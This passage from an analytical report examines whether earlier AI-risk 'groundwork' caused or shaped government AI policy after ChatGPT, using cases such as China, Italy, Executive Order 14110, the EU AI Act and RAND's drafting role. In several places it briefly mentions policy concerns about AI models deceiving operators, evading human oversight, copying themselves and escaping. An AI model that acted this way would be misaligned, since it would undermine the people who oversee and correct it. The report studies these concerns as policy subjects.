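Barnett's case is strongest against the claim that the groundwork caused governments to act, and he is less sure about its effect on the content of their policies. He recalled the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the user infringed no copyright, and he worried more about badly designed AI rules than about having none. If governments are ready to act but likely to write bad rules, someone with a good draft can do a lot of good.

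Yet he also expected the content of the rules to be fairly good by default. He gave a 60–90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, for instance by testing them in simulations or questioning altered copies. The forecast period has more than eight years left. He also expected the rules to become stricter as AI improved, but federal rules became looser in 2025.

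In the same thread, Harrison Durland asked for base rates on how often political talk of this kind leads to real action, but nobody supplied any. People can instead look for a proxy for what would have happened without the groundwork.

### Extending the earlier trend

The simplest stand-in for this counterfactual is the direction governments were already going. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) studied 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government listed as its key texts on AI strategy. He labelled paragraphs across about 2,300 pages by the problems, solutions and events officials discussed.

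The problem officials raised most often was how to realise AI's benefits. Innovation was the main theme of 40 documents, ethics of 12 and geopolitics of 4. Over half of the solutions involved cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, or a bigger technical workforce. Scandals, disasters and protests made up only about 4% of the events officials cited, and they hardly mentioned the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

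Extended to 2023, this trend predicts plenty of activity, including research money, training schemes, voluntary standards and many statements about trust. Some of this was already under way. Congress had ordered NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, for example, and NIST published it in January 2023 after two years of work. But the trend gives little reason to expect that developers would have to report their largest training runs to the government. The trend counts against the claim that groundwork caused Washington to act at all, and somewhat in favour of the claim that groundwork shaped the resulting policies.

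Schiff also tried to explain why ethical concerns so often disappeared between a document's introduction and its recommendations. One of several explanations he offered was that officials took up concerns that had a technical fix, such as privacy, and left the rest. NIST wrote in 2019 that it was unclear whether the science was good enough for standards on social and ethical questions. Schiff concluded that advocates who could turn their concerns into concrete solutions might find a willing audience. He last revised the paper in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so he could not have fitted this idea to the surge. Tests for dangerous abilities are the sort of concrete solution he meant, although he was writing mainly about matters such as bias and privacy.

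The study has obvious gaps as a baseline. It covers almost only the executive branch, a single researcher did the labelling, and it stops two years before ChatGPT. More fundamentally, the trend is not free of groundwork, because the period includes the 2016 research strategy from Matheny's task force.

Counts of laws and speeches cover more countries but give less detail about each one. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, counted one law mentioning AI across 127 countries in 2016 and 37 in 2022. The count fell to 28 in 2023, when attention to AI was highest, presumably because most laws take longer than a year to pass. But mentions of AI in legislative debates rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023.

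Such mentions had already grown about 6.5-fold between 2016 and 2022, or about 37% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 1,700 in 2023. So the old trend accounts for about half of the 2023 increase, and ChatGPT and what followed it account for the other half. This split is approximate because the set of countries changed a little between editions. The count also gives a passing remark about farm robots the same weight as a speech on extinction. Groundwork could have contributed to both halves of the increase, so the split doesn't isolate its effect.

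### Looking at China

If groundwork caused governments to act, countries where it had little influence should have done little. One of Barnett's readers proposed China as a test, since worries about human extinction from AI were less common there.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in an app, took effect in March 2022. It issued rules on deepfakes that November, days before ChatGPT was released. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, and the final version took effect on 15 August. China therefore had binding rules for public chatbots more than two months before Biden signed his executive order on AI and nearly a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force.

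This is strong evidence that a government can regulate AI quickly with little help from the AI risk community. Governments even appear to think of testing on their own. The Chinese rules require a security assessment for chatbots that could influence public opinion, and a February 2024 technical standard describes how providers should sample their training data and test the model with questions. Chinese officials may have got the idea from Western work on testing, but testing is also the obvious thing to do with a product that might go wrong.

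The content looks quite different, however. Acting on its own, the government tested for things it already cared about. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with breaches of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. Nearly all concern what a model tells its users or how its maker handles people's data.

China is still a doubtful stand-in for Britain or America. The Chinese state controls every mass medium and already had a regulator with the staff and legal powers to extend that control to new media, so it would probably have regulated chatbots under almost any circumstances. China also experienced a different shock, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there.

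There were also worries about advanced AI in China. A 2018 white paper from a Chinese standards institute called for regulation and assessment of systems that could threaten human safety, and a 2019 white paper from the national cybersecurity standards committee raised the possibility of algorithms that improve themselves. From 2022 to late 2023, China and Western countries held eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI, two of them on the safety and governance of the most advanced models. These contacts make China a less clean comparison, though they seem to have had little influence on the binding rules.

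Italy is a smaller test case, in a democracy. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. The authority relied on European privacy law, so it didn't need proposals from AI risk researchers. It asked about age checks and the legal basis for using personal data, and lifted the block when OpenAI made changes. The Italian and Chinese cases both suggest that regulators' default response to ChatGPT was to act quickly with whatever powers they already had.

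### Comparing texts from the same government

Comparing a policy with an earlier text from the same country avoids many of the differences between countries. The same reader who suggested China guessed that, without people worried about extinction, Biden's order would have looked more like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the same White House had published a year earlier.

| Subject | Blueprint, October 2022 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
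|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary principles | Instructions to agencies, and reporting duties for some developers |
| Systems covered | Automated systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services | Many of the same uses, plus very capable general models |
| Testing | Before deployment, with the intended use in mind | Developers of the largest models report the results of adversarial tests |
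| Dangers named | Unsafe or ineffective systems, discrimination, loss of privacy | These, plus help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control |
| Notice, and access to a human | Two of the five principles | Minimum practices for federal agencies |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Nothing | Developers report how they protect them; officials study the effects of publishing them |
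| Synthetic DNA | Nothing | Federally funded researchers must buy from suppliers that screen orders |

The order kept much of the Blueprint's agenda and added another. It directed agencies to adopt practices "derived from" the Blueprint, such as giving notice and checking for discrimination, when their use of AI affects people's rights or safety.

Some of the additions can be explained without the groundwork. After ChatGPT, any competent official would have wanted something on general-purpose models, and the order's sections on jobs and on labelling AI-made content respond to worries that were widely covered in the press. The DNA clause has a separate history, because the US health department had issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010.

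The clause on human control is harder to explain as a reaction to ChatGPT. The order defines its class of dangerous models partly by whether they could escape human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". ChatGPT often made things up, but it gave officials no reason to fear that it was evading oversight. People in AI safety had been writing about that possibility for years.

Something similar happened in Britain. SammyDMartin quoted the new AI Safety Institute's plan to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to human attempts to intervene, and noted that nobody had yet found a real case of a model faking its good behaviour. The plan fits better with the view that society needs groundwork to take such problems seriously, since governments acting by default usually start with harms that have already happened. SammyDMartin read it instead as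 support for Barnett's view that society takes them seriously by itself.

Comparing the two American texts still overstates the effect of groundwork. The White House science office wrote the Blueprint before the surge and focused mainly on civil rights, while security officials had a large part in the order. Rivalry with China, which had already led to export controls on AI chips, could also explain some of the order's new clauses. Both texts also followed years of groundwork, so the Blueprint doesn't show what the White House would have written in 2023 if nobody had ever worked on AI risk.

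The European texts allow a better comparison because one dates from just before the shock. On 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out, the member states' ambassadors approved a common position on the AI Act. Ministers formally adopted that position in December.

| Subject | Commission draft, April 2021 | Member states' text, November 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Articles 9 to 15 | Same subjects, softer in places | Same subjects under the same article numbers |
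| Banned practices | Four | Four | Eight |
| General-purpose AI | Nothing | High-risk duties where they apply, with details to follow | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| The most powerful models | Nothing | Nothing | Testing, reduction of large-scale risks, incident reports and security |

The middle column shows that the move to bring general-purpose AI into the law began before ChatGPT, so anyone comparing only the 2021 draft with the final Act would give the surge too much credit. The Future of Life Institute had asked for this change since 2021. Groundwork may well have helped, but through ordinary lobbying on a bill in progress, without any policy window.

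The extra duties for the most powerful models came after the shock and followed other proposals. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* describes how, after ChatGPT's release, some EU regulators proposed to classify systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk, while others thought them "not risky at all". Both groups were trying to fit ChatGPT into existing categories, much as Italy's regulator did with privacy law. Without groundwork, Europe might well have stopped there. Instead, the final Act has a separate tier for models with "systemic risk", and its preamble mentions models that make copies of themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The Alignment Research Center had begun testing models for the ability to copy themselves, among other abilities, in 2022.

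A bill changes a lot in three years regardless of outside events, so only some of the difference between two versions can be due to any one group. For example, the number of banned practices doubled, but the additions include scraping faces from the internet and reading employees' emotions, which digital-rights groups and members of the European Parliament had wanted to ban for their own reasons.

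Together, the stand-ins give little support to the claim that groundwork caused governments to act. Washington and Brussels were already working on AI, and China and Italy acted without the groundwork. The case that groundwork shaped the resulting policies is much stronger, though it depends on a few specific clauses about loss of control and dangerous abilities. The stand-ins don't measure whether groundwork made governments act sooner, because they show what each government did or was on course to do, but not when it would have done the rest.

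### An invented testing body

The value of hastening depends heavily on the assumed delay. Suppose a country opens a state body for testing AI models, using methods and staff that groundwork supplied. Without the groundwork, it would have opened an identical body D months later. Either body would grow steadily and reach full capacity after 24 months. Over ten years, the early body does the equivalent of 108 months of work at full capacity, because it loses 12 of the 120 months' worth while it grows.

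With a delay, the country loses D months of that work. The groundwork earns credit for those months and not for the whole institution.

| Assumed delay without groundwork | Work credited to groundwork | Share of the ten-year total | Extra capacity if a crisis comes in month 30 | Extra capacity if a crisis comes in month 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 11% | 25% of full capacity | None |
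| 24 months | 24 months | 22% | 75% | None |
| 36 months | 36 months | 33% | 100% | None |
| The body never opens | 108 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who say that groundwork "created" such a body are assuming the bottom row. If the body would have appeared 12 months later without the groundwork, they overstate the groundwork's contribution ninefold.

The last two columns matter more to someone preparing for a crunch period. If the crisis comes in month 30, a body that opened two years late has only a quarter of its full capacity, and one that opened three years late doesn't exist yet. By month 72 even the latest body has caught up, so the head start no longer helps, though the country will have benefited from it in the years between.

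Nobody knows D, so an honest estimate has to average over several values. Give 12, 24 and 36 months probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the expected delay is 20.4 months. Now add a chance p that the body would never have opened:

expected credit = (1 − p) × 20.4 + p × 108

With p at 10%, the credit rises to about 29 months, and more than a third of it comes from that one unlikely case. Two people who agree almost entirely about how governments behave can therefore reach quite different estimates of the groundwork's worth if only one of them rules out "never."

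How effective a body is can matter more than how early it starts. Suppose that without the groundwork, the body would have started 12 months later but been 20% more effective, because its founders had more time to think and better models to study. It would then do about 130 months' worth of work in nine years, compared with the early body's 120 in ten, so hastening it would have done slight harm. This is a version of Barnett's worry about hasty regulation. If the later body had instead lacked good test methods and been 20% less effective, the groundwork would deserve credit for about 34 months of work rather than 12.

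For the real British institute, it may be more useful to ask how long staffing would have taken than when it would have opened. Hogarth, its chair, wrote in a progress report quoted in *On the UK Summit* that the hardest part had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. When he arrived in June 2023, his department had one full-time researcher working on the most advanced models. Without a community of researchers already worried about AI risk, Britain might have opened its institute on the same day and spent another year or two looking for people to work in it.

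The security incidents of 2026, after which the government gave the institute more money, would probably have led Britain to set one up if it had none. They came about three years after the actual founding. If Leicht was right that such harms would have caused alarm anyway, the groundwork brought the founding forward by at most about three years. It may also have affected the quality of the tests.

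## Checking participants' accounts against documents

Ian Hogarth, who did the hiring for the British institute, says that hiring was the hardest part of building it. He may well be right, but he is describing his own work, as are the sources of much of the evidence about 2023. The people who know best how an idea reached a minister or a president are usually the people who took it there, and both they and their opponents have a stake in how others tell the story.

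### Lost failures, improved memories and shared credit

Survivorship bias is the error of judging from successes because failures left little record. A researcher whose test method a government adopts is invited to talk about it, while one whose draft bill nobody read moves on and usually writes nothing. Anyone who later collects the published stories will find that preparation worked in nearly all of them.

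Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. He told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they too gave a higher probability to the ending they had heard. In a related study with Ruth Beyth, students forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and many later remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

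Self-serving attribution means crediting success to one's own efforts and blaming failure on circumstances. In a 1980 study of newspaper sports pages, Richard Lau and Dan Russell found that players and coaches pointed to their own team's qualities more often after a win than after a loss. People can also overclaim without vanity. In a 1979 study, Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked husbands and wives to estimate their own share of 20 household activities. For 16 of the 20, the couples' shares added up to more than 100% on average. They overclaimed even for unflattering things such as starting arguments, probably because people remember what they did themselves better than what somebody else did. Five organisations could similarly each honestly recall supplying 40% of a policy, even though those shares add up to 200%.

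### "So unprepared"

All three biases appear in a summer 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a website where many people who work on AI risk write. Ras1513, who started the discussion, had read the site for about ten years but mostly let its AI discussions "float by". The opening post, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), asked why nobody had spent the previous decade training spokespeople, hiring policy advocates and writing material for the public, since it seemed "so obvious in retrospect" that the battle would be decided in policy and public debate.

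One commenter objected that this was hindsight bias, because many futures were possible and people might have prepared for the wrong one. Ras1513 agreed and added a note to the top of the post. Other replies explained why the need had not been obvious. One recalled that in the early 2000s people usually expected a clever individual to build advanced AI in a basement, and a plan for lobbying Congress is of little use against that.

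The replies disagreed about whether the premise was true. One commenter thought public communication had gone well since ChatGPT, and that this was "obviously because of the 20 years of groundwork" laid by the site's own community and by effective altruists. The commenter listed good outcomes, including sympathetic newspaper articles, responsive opinion polls and British government money, but gave no evidence connecting them to the groundwork. The organiser of AI Safety Info, a volunteer project that answers common questions about AI risk, wrote that the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep", shortly after listing the preparatory projects he or she had built. That may be a fair description of both the movement and the organiser's own work, but someone with a self-serving bias would give the same account.

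Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had been surprised by how suddenly the surge came, had chosen to advise important decision-makers privately from inside a company. He thought this plan had "fared pretty well" but added that the public would not see much evidence of it, so outsiders can do little with the claim. His regret that the community did not have more "huge asks" ready is more useful. He had assumed that its requests to governments would grow gradually as more people were convinced. Hendrycks's account of having foreseen the surge comes from the same discussion, months after the event, so the Nixon study applies to it. In his favour, he also mentioned a disappointing writing contest and a paper he had published about a year too early.

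The most informative reply came from a former employee of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who mostly described things that had not happened. Around 2019, people there foresaw that researchers worried about present harms from AI and researchers worried about future catastrophe would fight in public. They had specific ideas for preventing this, such as having each group attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time. An effort to design tests for good public communication about extreme risks also stalled for lack of people. The institute had dozens of such topics, and each got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's attention. Projects like these rarely appear in histories of the groundwork because they produced nothing to cite.

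An account from Washington supports Shah's regret. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath, describes the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash held with congressional staff in May and June 2023, while working with the Center for AI Safety. He had first consulted 10 to 20 specialists in AI governance. Most of them had never spoken to congressional staff, and one prominent specialist told him not to go. The staffers were curious and open-minded. Many of them asked to see draft legislation, and he had none. Shah and Akash worked in different places and had no obvious reason to coordinate their accounts. Because their admissions also reflect poorly on their own community, they deserve more weight than claims of success would.

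Akash also helped to draft the centre's statement on extinction risk. The idea was on a list of about 20 projects, and hardly anyone has written about the others. When he first heard of it, he wondered what another open letter could achieve. Looking back, he finds the reasoning behind it "very solid". He deserves credit for reporting both opinions, because most people would remember only the later one.

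### Forty invented projects

An example with invented numbers shows how far the published record can mislead even if everyone who writes is honest. Suppose people completed 40 preparatory projects before the surge, and governments used 10 of them. People from 8 of the 10 used projects later published a retrospective, as did people from 3 of the 30 unused ones.

| | Published a retrospective | Published nothing | Total |
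|---|---|---|---|
| Used by a government | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not used | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 11 | 29 | 40 |

A reader who finds all 11 retrospectives will count 8 successes and conclude that 73% of preparation succeeds, when the true figure is 25%. Reading the retrospectives more carefully cannot correct this error, because 27 of the 30 failures are missing from them.

A list of projects made before the outcome was known would close most of this gap. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has published a database of its grants with recipients, dates, amounts and purposes. A researcher could take every grant for AI policy made before 30 November 2022 and find out what became of each. Even checking a random sample would help. In the example, a random ten of the 29 silent projects would include, on average, fewer than one that a government used, which is enough to show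 that the 73% is far too high.

The cut-off date matters because counting later grants as preparation would make donors look more far-sighted than they were. The list would include the $55 million Open Philanthropy gave to help launch CSET, a further $42 million for CSET in 2021, and nearly $3 million set aside in 2022 for the first group of Washington fellows. It would leave out the $15.5 million Open Philanthropy gave to the think tank RAND in April and May 2023, when a donor could already see which organisations had the government's attention.

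Even a funder's complete list of grants omits unpaid work, rejected applications and projects with other funders. One large funder, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed with its parent company in the month ChatGPT came out. A single grant to a think tank may also pay for dozens of reports, so the researcher would have to decide what counts as one project before looking at which projects succeeded.

Some successes are also kept quiet, like the two in the table. Officials often dislike admitting that an outsider wrote their text, and after the FTX scandal some policies probably had a better chance if nobody connected them with effective altruism. Published accounts can therefore understate a particular project's influence and still overstate how often projects succeed.

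### The critics' side

In autumn 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

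The article documents access well but says much less about results. Young's office replied that its fellow was a biosecurity specialist with little involvement in AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. The clearest attempt at influence in the article is an email that Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Congress did not enact a licensing law, so "took over Washington" is a strong description of the network's influence.

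Some of the critics had their own priorities to defend. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which focused on civil rights. He told Politico that Congress has a very limited attention span for technology, so any time it gave to extinction was time lost to the problems he cared about. A story about the other side's money appeals to people who are losing a contest for attention, because it explains the loss without conceding that the other side had better arguments. That story may still be true, but the objection from Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, doesn't depend on it. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest, which would be a fair complaint even about a fellow with no influence.

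The network had reasons to understate its role in public. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, and both organisations denied selecting them for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico then found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which stated that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The document, written before the press began asking questions, shows that the funder had those beliefs in mind when it set up the programme, but it doesn't prove that anyone screened the fellows for them.

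Akash and hath describe the same months differently. Akash thought many people overestimated the "inside game" in Washington and that, for the most part, nobody "has the ball". In the LessWrong discussion, another person who worked there wrote that they knew 10 to 20 people in AI policy fairly well and perhaps 100 slightly. The commenter said most of them had started before 2022 and reported no sign of a hidden group directing them. Both descriptions fit the facts in Politico's article, because a donor can fund many people without controlling what they do. Following a single provision helps show whether those people changed a policy.

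### How 10^26 got into the order

Training a language model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and the total is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 of these operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. The Commerce Department could replace these provisional thresholds.

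No company had released a model above the main computing threshold. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, put the threshold at roughly 100 times the computing used to train GPT-4. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would make the threshold only about five times that amount. OpenAI has never published the total for GPT-4.

For years, researchers had counted the operations used to train AI models. People at OpenAI published estimates for notable models in 2018, and the researchers who went on to found Epoch published a longer series early in 2022. This work counts as groundwork as this report uses the term, but the researchers measured computing without proposing where a government should set a threshold.

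Jason Matheny, CSET's founder, made an early public proposal with numbers, after he had worked in the Biden White House and become head of RAND. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 April, Matheny (2023) recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. Others may have suggested this earlier. Almost every item on Matheny's list has a counterpart in the order.

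| Item | Matheny, April 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Defense Production Act | Defense Production Act |
| Training runs | More than 10^27 bit operations | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data |
| Clusters | More than 1,000 AI chips | At least 10^20 operations per second |
| Size of model | More than 100 billion parameters | "At least tens of billions" of parameters, as part of a definition |
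| Cloud customers | Screening, required through defence contracts | Reports on foreign customers who train large models |
| Safety controls built into chips | Investment in research | Nothing |

The limits for training runs use different units, so the tenfold gap between the figures may not be real. Matheny did not define a bit operation. If it means one operation multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.25 × 10^26 on 8-bit numbers, and the two limits are nearly the same. The limits for clusters are far apart, since reaching 10^20 operations per second took roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of the best chips of 2023, so whoever settled the final text did not simply copy the testimony.

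The choice of law is a more distinctive match than the numbers. Matheny had recommended the Defense Production Act for this purpose six months before Biden used it, and it was not the obvious choice. The Act dates from the Korean War, and presidents mostly use it to direct industrial production in emergencies. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of it inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023).

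But the testimony came almost five months after ChatGPT's release and was a product of the surge, so it can't count as groundwork. If groundwork explains the reporting rule, it does so through the earlier measurements and people such as Matheny and Alstott, who had spent years on AI policy and had both worked in the Biden White House. This fits Shah's and Akash's recollection that there were no detailed proposals ready to use.

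### Two other explanations for the number

AI companies also proposed thresholds. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested international oversight for projects above a certain level of capability or resources such as computing. In July seven companies made commitments to the White House that covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A reporting threshold above every released model suited the companies because it imposed no duties on their current products.

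Also in July, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and more than 20 co-authors published a paper on regulating the most advanced models. It gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold a regulator might set. This is the closest match for the number itself, but it doesn't help much in choosing between groundwork and company influence as explanations, because the co-authors included both Jess Whittlestone, who had urged governments in 2021 to monitor AI, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

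The match on the number is weak evidence, because people who set such limits tend to choose round powers of ten. The EU, for example, settled on 10^25 for its own law a few weeks after Biden's order. An official who wanted a threshold somewhat above GPT-4's training compute, and who had seen Epoch's estimate or one like it, would probably have picked 10^26 without having read any proposal.

The remaining explanation is that officials extended their existing approach to chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, defining those chips partly by their speed multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Matheny's "bit operations" look like the same measure applied to a whole training run. Defense Daily reported that a witness at the April hearing described the chip controls as first steps towards a "governance system". The bureau that runs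 the controls also uses the Defense Production Act to survey industries, so its staff could have come up with a reporting rule for large training runs on their own.

However, the export controls were not independent of the groundwork. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses papers released under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, while at the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help shape AI policy. The news site Semafor called Buchanan one of the "key architects" of the chip restrictions. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Even if he acted entirely on his own judgement, CSET had used Open Philanthropy's money to pay him to study these subjects. Crediting the threshold to export-control practice may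 therefore hide part of the groundwork's effect.

### What RAND admitted

In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in the order. According to the letter (Cruz 2024), Matheny had said that RAND helped draft the order, days before Biden signed it. Politico reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied substantial drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains the reporting rule. A RAND spokesman then described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

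RAND seems to have given a more modest account of its role in Biden's executive order as its audience changed. That role was an achievement before the signing but had become a liability by December. Liberty Nation, a conservative website, repeated an AI researcher's charge to Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation". DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND's defence that it exists to do research on important topics and share it.

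Cruz had motives too. His letter describes the order as a plan to spy on Americans and restrict speech, and he can use RAND's role to present it as the work of special interests. He notes that the order contains all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony of 19 September 2023. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because if Alstott was already helping with the order by then, he may have recommended to the Senate what he knew the White House was about to do.

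RAND and its critics agree that RAND recommended some provisions before the White House adopted them. This is probably true, since the two sides have opposite motives. They disagree about how much of the text RAND wrote, and neither has established what the White House would have written without RAND.

### Weighing a document against a claim

Process tracing is a method for testing a causal claim about a single case. For each piece of evidence, one asks how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be under the rival explanations. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

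new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

If the claim that groundwork put the reporting threshold into the order has an illustrative starting probability of 40%, its odds are 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.67. Finding a document that is three times as likely to exist if the claim is true raises the odds to 2, a probability of 67%. The increase depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, so a document with a 30% chance of existing under the groundwork explanation and 10% under its rivals would raise the probability as much as one with 90% and 30%.

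An insider's statement that the groundwork was decisive is much weaker evidence. Insiders would probably say so if it were true, but many would sincerely believe it even if it were false. If the statement is only 1.2 times as likely under the groundwork explanation as otherwise, it raises the probability of that explanation from 40% to 44% (odds of 0.67 to 0.8).

Admissions against the speaker's interest deserve a higher likelihood ratio. In December 2023 RAND admitted a role in the order, although it would have gained by denying one. If someone gives that admission a ratio of 2 and Matheny's testimony a ratio of 3 because of its unusual choice of law, they arrive at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. That is somewhat too high even if both ratios are right, because multiplying them assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, and both concern the same few people at RAND.

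Counting repeated reports as separate evidence is a worse version of the same mistake. Cruz's account looks like a separate source because it is on Senate Commerce Committee letterhead, but it relies on Politico for the RAND drafts, as do DailyAI and Liberty Nation. Suppose the original report deserves a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Counting it once raises a probability of 40% to 50%, but counting it four times raises it to 77%, even though the three later accounts add no new evidence.

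### Papers that would settle the matter

The best evidence would be dated drafts of Section 4 that show who made each change. If a White House draft from before RAND's involvement already had a computing threshold, the claim that RAND brought the idea would be wrong. If the threshold first appeared in text from RAND, the claim would be close to proven. Unusual details would be stronger evidence than the round number used for the main threshold. For example, if an outside draft included the separate 10^23 threshold for biological data, the match would be very hard to explain as coincidence.

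Such a draft would show the route the idea took, but officials might have reached the same rule another way a month later. Judging that would require the notes of the officials who considered alternatives. A Commerce Department memo proposing to extend its chip rules to training runs would strengthen the export-control explanation, especially if it was written before April 2023. A company's submission with the same number and wording would strengthen the case for company influence.

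Most of these papers are probably still closed to the public. Cruz asked RAND for a detailed account of its role by 27 September 2024, and his letter includes none of the drafts. The papers in the Washington Examiner's April 2026 story concern Buchanan's hiring rather than the wording of the order. Federal agencies have to answer requests for their records now, but the law lets them withhold internal drafts and advice. The public can begin requesting the White House's own files in January 2030, five years after Biden left office, but a departing president may keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years.

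## Separating groundwork from company lobbying and international rivalry

Company influence and rivalry with China could each explain the computing threshold in Biden's order, even if the groundwork had no effect. Both explanations also apply to most of what governments did during the surge. AI companies lobbied on nearly every measure, and governments wanted to stay ahead of China, lead the world on AI or protect a national firm. The groundwork's effect can't be isolated simply by subtracting the effects of companies and rivalry, because people worried about AI risk had founded some of the companies and become government officials.

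### What the companies asked for

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could withdraw a licence if a company broke safety standards. He also proposed outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape. At least four senators, including the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and no new agency.

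OpenAI lobbied for lighter rules in Brussels in 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The draft AI Act placed its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and in June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they worried that general-purpose models would fall into that class. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself. OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting exam questions that a person would then check.

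The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and put a shorter list of duties on "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI told TIME it supported. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. She may be right, but Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same thing, and a law's resemblance to an earlier request is no better evidence for the effect of lobbying than for the effect of groundwork. The timing is more useful because OpenAI was already resisting the high-risk label before ChatGPT came out, so the surge can't have caused that preference. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company had not explained what good regulation would look like, which suggests that it had a clearer idea of what it wanted to avoid than of what it wanted.

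In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would, among other things, test whether their models could copy themselves. OpenAI had already let the Alignment Research Center test GPT-4 for this before the model's release in March 2023. So the test went from groundwork to company practice, then to Altman's advice to the Senate, and then to the White House commitments. The companies risked little by making these commitments, because nobody could enforce them.

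### Counting lobbyists

Public Citizen, an American consumer group that favours stricter rules for AI, used lobbying disclosures filed with the House of Representatives to count the organisations that reported lobbying on AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026, *Generative Influence*). The count was 304 in 2022, after two years of little change, and rose to 594 in 2023, 821 in 2024 and 1,024 in 2025.

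Other counts also show a rise, though their totals differ. *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (Cheng and Tanglis, 2024) left out data centres and found 566 organisations in 2023, up from 272. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 that year, almost triple its 2022 figure, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

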